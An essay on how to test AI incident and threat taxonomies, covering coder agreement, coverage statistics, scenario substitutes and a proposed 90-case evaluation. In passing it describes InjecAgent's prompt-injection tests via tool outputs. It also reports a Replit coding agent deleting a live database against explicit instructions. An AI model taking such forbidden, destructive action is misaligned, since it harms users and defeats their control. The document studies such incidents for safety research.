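A small test can show that a taxonomy is bad more easily than it can show that one is good. If coders agreed on only 2 of 10 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate would be 3% to 56%, which is enough reason to rewrite the definitions. A 10-incident test is therefore worth running before anyone pays for a larger one.

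Similar arithmetic applies to coverage. Suppose 30 incidents all fit a taxonomy. If 10% of incidents in general did not fit, the chance of drawing 30 that do would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a misfit rate of 10% is about the highest that is still plausible. Statisticians use the rule of three for such cases. When something has not happened in n cases, the upper end of the 95% interval for its rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 incidents with no misfits.

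Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it, but adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. The same caution applies to taxonomies, because coders who have to choose a category and have no way to mark it as a poor fit will record no misfits, however many there are.

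The rule of three also applies only if the designers did not use the 30 incidents to write their categories.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the incidents that designers worked from to estimate the chance that the next incident will be of an unseen kind. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it as the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If designers sort 60 incidents into kinds, and nine of the kinds appear only once, that chance is about 9/60, or 15%.

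We can see why this works by setting aside each of the 60 incidents in turn and checking whether the other 59 include one of the same kind. They do not for the nine one-off incidents, so the incident set aside would have looked new nine times out of 60.

The estimate is rough. If five other kinds appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 29%.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to situations that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. This is useful for taxonomies too, because one example is hardly enough to test a definition. The share of future incidents that will belong to kinds seen exactly once is about twice the number of kinds seen twice, divided by the number of incidents. Here that is 2 × 5/60, or 17%. Adding the 15% for unseen kinds gives 32%, so nearly a third of future incidents would be of kinds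 the designers had seen at most once.

All these figures depend on how finely someone divides incidents into kinds. If every incident is its own kind, the estimate is 100%, and if all incidents are one kind, "AI failures", it is zero. Designers should use the level of detail at which they would want to create a new category.

The estimate also assumes that incidents are independent draws from a population whose proportions stay the same, as *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) sets out. Changing technology breaks this assumption. Sixty incidents from a year when most products were chatbots are of very little use for predicting the next 60 if many of those involve agents that can delete files or spend money.

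Incidents also come in waves, such as when a new scam or faulty product leads to several similar stories. If the 60 reports consist of 12 waves of five, no kind appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, even though the next wave could easily be something new. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when successive observations tend to repeat, the estimate can stay wrong no matter how large the sample grows.

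Because reporting is selective, the estimate applies to the next *reported* incident. If journalists ignore the tenth case of a familiar failure but cover anything strange, one-off incidents will be overrepresented in the sample and the estimate will be too high for incidents in general. Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that official guidance advises companies against using such reports to calculate how common a side effect is, and emphasises the rule of three instead. That rule needs a known number of patients, and AI databases seldom have an equivalent figure.

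Even with perfect sampling, small probabilities are hard to estimate. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can estimate the unseen share with a small relative error for every possible distribution. An estimate of 1% when the truth is 0.1% is off by less than one percentage point, but it is ten times the true value. Designers can therefore use Good–Turing to check whether their list is badly incomplete, but it is a poor way to estimate the risk of a rare disaster.

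### Substitutes for new incidents

Written scenarios are the easiest substitute for real incidents. A designer can write three cases for a category that has no incidents yet, or two versions of one case that differ only in whether a user approved the agent's action. Dozens of people can then code them, as the naval aviators did with two mishaps.

Using many coders matters because individuals can differ widely. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* used a statistical model to estimate that the least sensitive of the 30 reviewers recognised about 6% of adverse events and the most sensitive 93%.

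Adding coders does not make up for having few scenarios. If 40 people code five scenarios, they produce 200 labels but cover only five situations. Scenarios also tend to contain exactly the facts needed to classify them, because the people who write them know the taxonomy. They can show whether coders understand the definitions, but they are weak evidence that the taxonomy covers real incidents. It helps if an outsider writes the scenarios from real reports and keeps the irrelevant details and the gaps.

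Near misses are real events, so nobody has to invent the details. But Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for monitoring them in AI, although established high-risk industries have such systems. Near misses may also overrepresent mistakes that safeguards can catch, so they are more useful for testing whether coders agree about causes than whether the categories cover serious harm.

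Accidents with older automation, such as the Uber crash, often have official findings that can supply the reference labels. Categories of harm and human supervision should carry over to newer systems, but categories of technical cause may not. In the Agent Incident Registry, for example, 36 of the 487 records are outside the scope of OWASP's top ten for AI agents, mainly because they involve failures of perception or planning in systems that are not generative. Testing that list on self-driving accidents would turn up many misfits, most of them irrelevant to the list's purpose.

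Incidents that come to light after the designers have finalized the taxonomy are the best test, since nobody could have written the categories to fit them. Szopinski, Schoormann and Kundisch, in *Criteria as a Prelude for Guiding Taxonomy Evaluation*, recommend repeating the evaluation as new cases appear. They describe a team that developed a taxonomy in 2017, searched for new cases in 2018 and published a re-evaluated version in 2019. Designers have to wait for new incidents, which have the same reporting gaps as old ones. They also have to resist improving the definitions during the test.

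### From public incidents to test scenarios

Testing produces many failures, and developers can reproduce them. If developers choose test inputs at random, the results can also fit the assumptions behind Good–Turing much better than a news database does. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper limit on the probability of failures not yet seen, which holds even if developers use the results so far to decide when to stop testing. The limit applies only when the system is used in ways that resemble the tests.

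The Agent Incident Registry provides a way to check how far a set of tests resembles public incidents. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, found 602 candidates and merged duplicates to get 487 records. Each record has a quotation from its source and a permanent identifier. It also has standard fields for:

- the part of the system involved, from 12 "surfaces" such as coding agents, browser agents and memory stores
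- how the event began, from eight families such as hidden instructions, misuse or an agent acting with no adversary
- the AI's role, such as acting itself or being the target
- whether anyone suffered a real consequence

A test designer can describe each test case using the same fields and look for combinations that occur in public incidents but not in the tests. Kumar and colleagues did this for InjecAgent, a set of tests in which an attacker hides instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. InjecAgent combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. All of them start with an attacker, and they cover only three of the 12 surfaces.

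The registry, by contrast, has 92 failures with no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. In one, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A taxonomy built from InjecAgent's failures could classify all 1,054 cases correctly and still have no category for the Replit deletion.

This comparison covers only one set of tests, and the registry's counts can't be used to rank the missing tests by importance, because a surface with two public incidents may need more testing than one with 50. The registry also lists the way the event began as "other" in 113 records (23%). For 390 records (80%), the sources give no information about how safeguards performed, so a test designer can often learn from a record what went wrong but seldom which safeguard should have stopped it.

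### Existing rules for judging a taxonomy

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) lists seven principles for admitting new taxonomies: relevance, scientific rigour, practical applicability, neutrality, maintenance, licensing and interoperability. Some of the details are demanding. For instance, classifiers should have established expertise, and definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes about classification.

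None of the principles requires a test of agreement or coverage. Peer review is "strongly preferred", but a reviewer who reads a definition can't tell whether two coders would apply it the same way. The policy also favours taxonomies already applied to all the relevant incidents. This is a demanding standard, since Sidhu and colleagues note that no taxonomy in the database covers every incident. Classifying 60 incidents six times would reveal more about a new taxonomy than classifying 360 incidents once.

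Researchers in information systems, who study how organisations use computers, have thought about this for longer. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) reported that most of them were developing taxonomies ad hoc. It proposed a method that alternates between examining real cases and reasoning from concepts until the taxonomy meets a set of "ending conditions". Eight of these are objective, such as having at least one case in every category and adding no new categories in the last round. The other five require judgement about whether the taxonomy is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

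The objective conditions are easy to check, but meeting them shows less than it seems to. If the last round covered only 10 incidents and none needed a new category, up to about 26% of future incidents might still need one. The rule against empty categories does not suit threat taxonomies. Szopinski and colleagues mention researchers who dropped the rule because some of their categories described features that no real product had yet.

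The method does not require independent coders to agree. Nickerson and colleagues can offer only one sufficient condition for usefulness, that other people use the taxonomy, and they admit this is circular. The standard is particularly weak for AI, where people may use a taxonomy simply because a well-known database displays it.

*An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 articles and found that only 56 (34%) included an evaluation of their taxonomy, most often an illustration using real examples. An illustration shows that the designers can use their own taxonomy. The review proposes an 18-step process in which designers choose the goals of the evaluation before they start building the taxonomy.

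Szopinski and colleagues found 43 criteria for evaluating taxonomies in 54 articles. Usefulness appeared in 34 of the articles and reliability in only four. The reviewers' own agreement, measured by kappa, was at least 0.89 on whether an article built or evaluated a taxonomy but 0.62 on which criteria it used, so even specialists found some classifications difficult.

The closest model for testing an AI taxonomy comes from software engineering. Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies*, propose three steps:

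| Step | Criteria | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Generality, appropriateness, orthogonality | Share of relevant features that a category covers; share of categories in use |
| Applicability | Reliability, correctness, ease of use | Agreement between users; precision and recall; a usability questionnaire |
| Purpose | Relevance, novelty, significance | Share of relevant categories; comparison with earlier taxonomies |

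The method measures agreement and correctness separately, which is clearly better than asking whether a taxonomy seems useful. But it lets designers demonstrate applicability themselves when a study with outside users isn't feasible. For an incident taxonomy that several organisations will share, this exception would remove the most informative part of the test.

### An affordable test for a new taxonomy

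A reasonable test of an AI taxonomy could use six coders and 90 cases. The designers would first publish a numbered version of the codebook, state how they plan to use the counts, and decide what results would be good enough. They would then not change the codebook until the coding was finished.

The coders should be people like those who will use the taxonomy, and none should have helped design it. They would form two teams of three. Each team would train separately, using only the codebook and a few practice cases, and every coder would then classify the same 90 cases alone.

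| Cases | Number | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen incidents first reported after publication of the codebook | 60 | Agreement and coverage |
| Scenarios written by an outsider | 20 | Rare categories, and pairs that coders may confuse |
| Older incidents with official findings | 10 | Accuracy |

At 15 minutes per incident and five per scenario, each coder would need about 19 hours, plus four hours of training. The six coders would need roughly 140 hours in total, which is less than a month of full-time work for one person. A team without that much time could start with the scenarios and 10 incidents, which would still expose serious problems.

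For each case, coders would choose a category and mark it as a good or poor fit. They could instead answer that no category fits or that the report has too little detail. An incident would count as covered if at least four of the six coders reported a good fit. If all six reported a good fit but chose three different categories, the categories would overlap, and adding another would probably make the overlap worse.

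Six coders make 15 pairs, six within a team and nine across teams. If agreement is clearly higher within teams than across them, that suggests gaps in the codebook. The analyst should publish Krippendorff's alpha for the whole group and, for each category, the number of incidents that both coders in a pair, only one or neither assigned to it. For severity, the analyst should also publish weighted kappa and the share of exact matches.

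The most practical measure is the difference between the two teams' totals for each category. Suppose one team files 12 of the 60 incidents under "misuse" and the other files 18. If the count rose from 12 this year to 18 next year, a change of staff could explain the whole increase, so nobody should publish it as a trend.

Sixty incidents would give moderately precise results. If a pair of coders agreed on 42 of them (70%), the interval would be about 57% to 81%. If every incident fitted the taxonomy, up to about 5% of future incidents might still not fit. If six did not fit, the interval for the misfit rate would be 4% to 21%. The 15 pairs of coders produce 900 comparisons, but these are not independent because they all come from the same 60 incidents. Repeatedly resampling whole incidents and recalculating the scores would give a fairer interval.

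Ten incidents with official findings can reveal only large errors. They are mainly useful for tracing the coders' mistakes to particular definitions or to facts missing from the early reports. A category that accounts for 5% of incidents would appear only about three times among the 60. If the only other evidence for it comes from scenarios, evaluators should report it as untested on real incidents.

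A language model could serve as a seventh coder in the same test at little extra cost. The analyst would give it the unchanged codebook as its prompt and compare its coding with each person's separately. If the model needs instructions beyond the codebook, people may need them too.

The published results should include every coder's original labels, the codebook, an account of how the cases were chosen and a list of those that did not fit. It also helps to show how much disputed labels affect the conclusions. Kumar and colleagues did this for cases where it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. Harm occurred in 33% of the records where they judged that the agent had acted, but that figure could range from 27% to 42% depending on how the disputed cases were settled. Their results also depended on who published the reports. In their main sample, leaving out the ten largest sources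 raised the share with actual harm from 24% to 40%.

Kaplan and colleagues say designers should repeat the whole evaluation after any change to a taxonomy. That is the safest rule, but it could discourage people from correcting an obviously confusing sentence. For a small change, it should be enough to test the affected categories, and those most easily confused with them, on new cases.

### What the results would justify

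The same test supports different claims for incident taxonomies and threat taxonomies:

| Result | Claim for an incident taxonomy | Claim for a threat taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The teams agree on real incidents | Separate teams can produce comparable counts for the categories tested | People can classify known attacks consistently |
| Coders agree on scenarios | The definitions work when the facts are clear | The definitions work for described attacks, including ones that have not happened |
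| Few incidents fail to fit | The categories cover most of what this database currently receives | The list has no large gap among reported attacks |
| A category stays empty | It may be unnecessary, if other sources are also empty | Very little |

*Towards an Improved Taxonomy of Attacks related to Digital Identities* (2024) includes replicability and completeness among its criteria for an attack taxonomy. Replicability, meaning that repeated attempts at classification give the same result, is easy to test with scenarios. Completeness is much harder to test, because the attacks that matter most may not exist yet. Someone can show that a threat taxonomy is incomplete by finding an attack it omits, but no test can conclusively show that it is complete.

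A good result for either kind of taxonomy would not show how common a harm is outside the database, which threat deserves the most money, or whether acting on the categories would prevent anything. Establishing those claims requires data on how much people use AI systems, or a comparison with organisations that did not act.

### Whether standards would come too early

Designers may reasonably object that AI is changing too fast for standards. Coders agree most easily about things they already understand, so an old category such as physical injury will tend to score higher on a test of agreement than a new one such as deception by an agent. If a database required a minimum score, designers could reach it by deleting their most original categories.

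A minimum score for admission would probably have this effect, but a requirement to publish the results would not. The AI Incident Database could ask for a test like the one above and admit the taxonomy whatever the score. Designers could mark new categories as provisional. Coders would use them and researchers could read the incidents, but nobody would publish trends from them yet. Minimum scores make more sense when a regulator or insurer bases decisions on the counts, because mistakes then cost other people money.

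Categories can also become fixed without any standard, as the AI Incident Database's outdated list of MIT subdomains shows. Regular testing would give designers a reason to revise them. If designers classified 60 new incidents every year, a rise from one misfit to nine would be hard to explain by chance, and they would know they needed new categories. A rise from one to four could easily be chance, and they could keep the taxonomy unchanged for another year.
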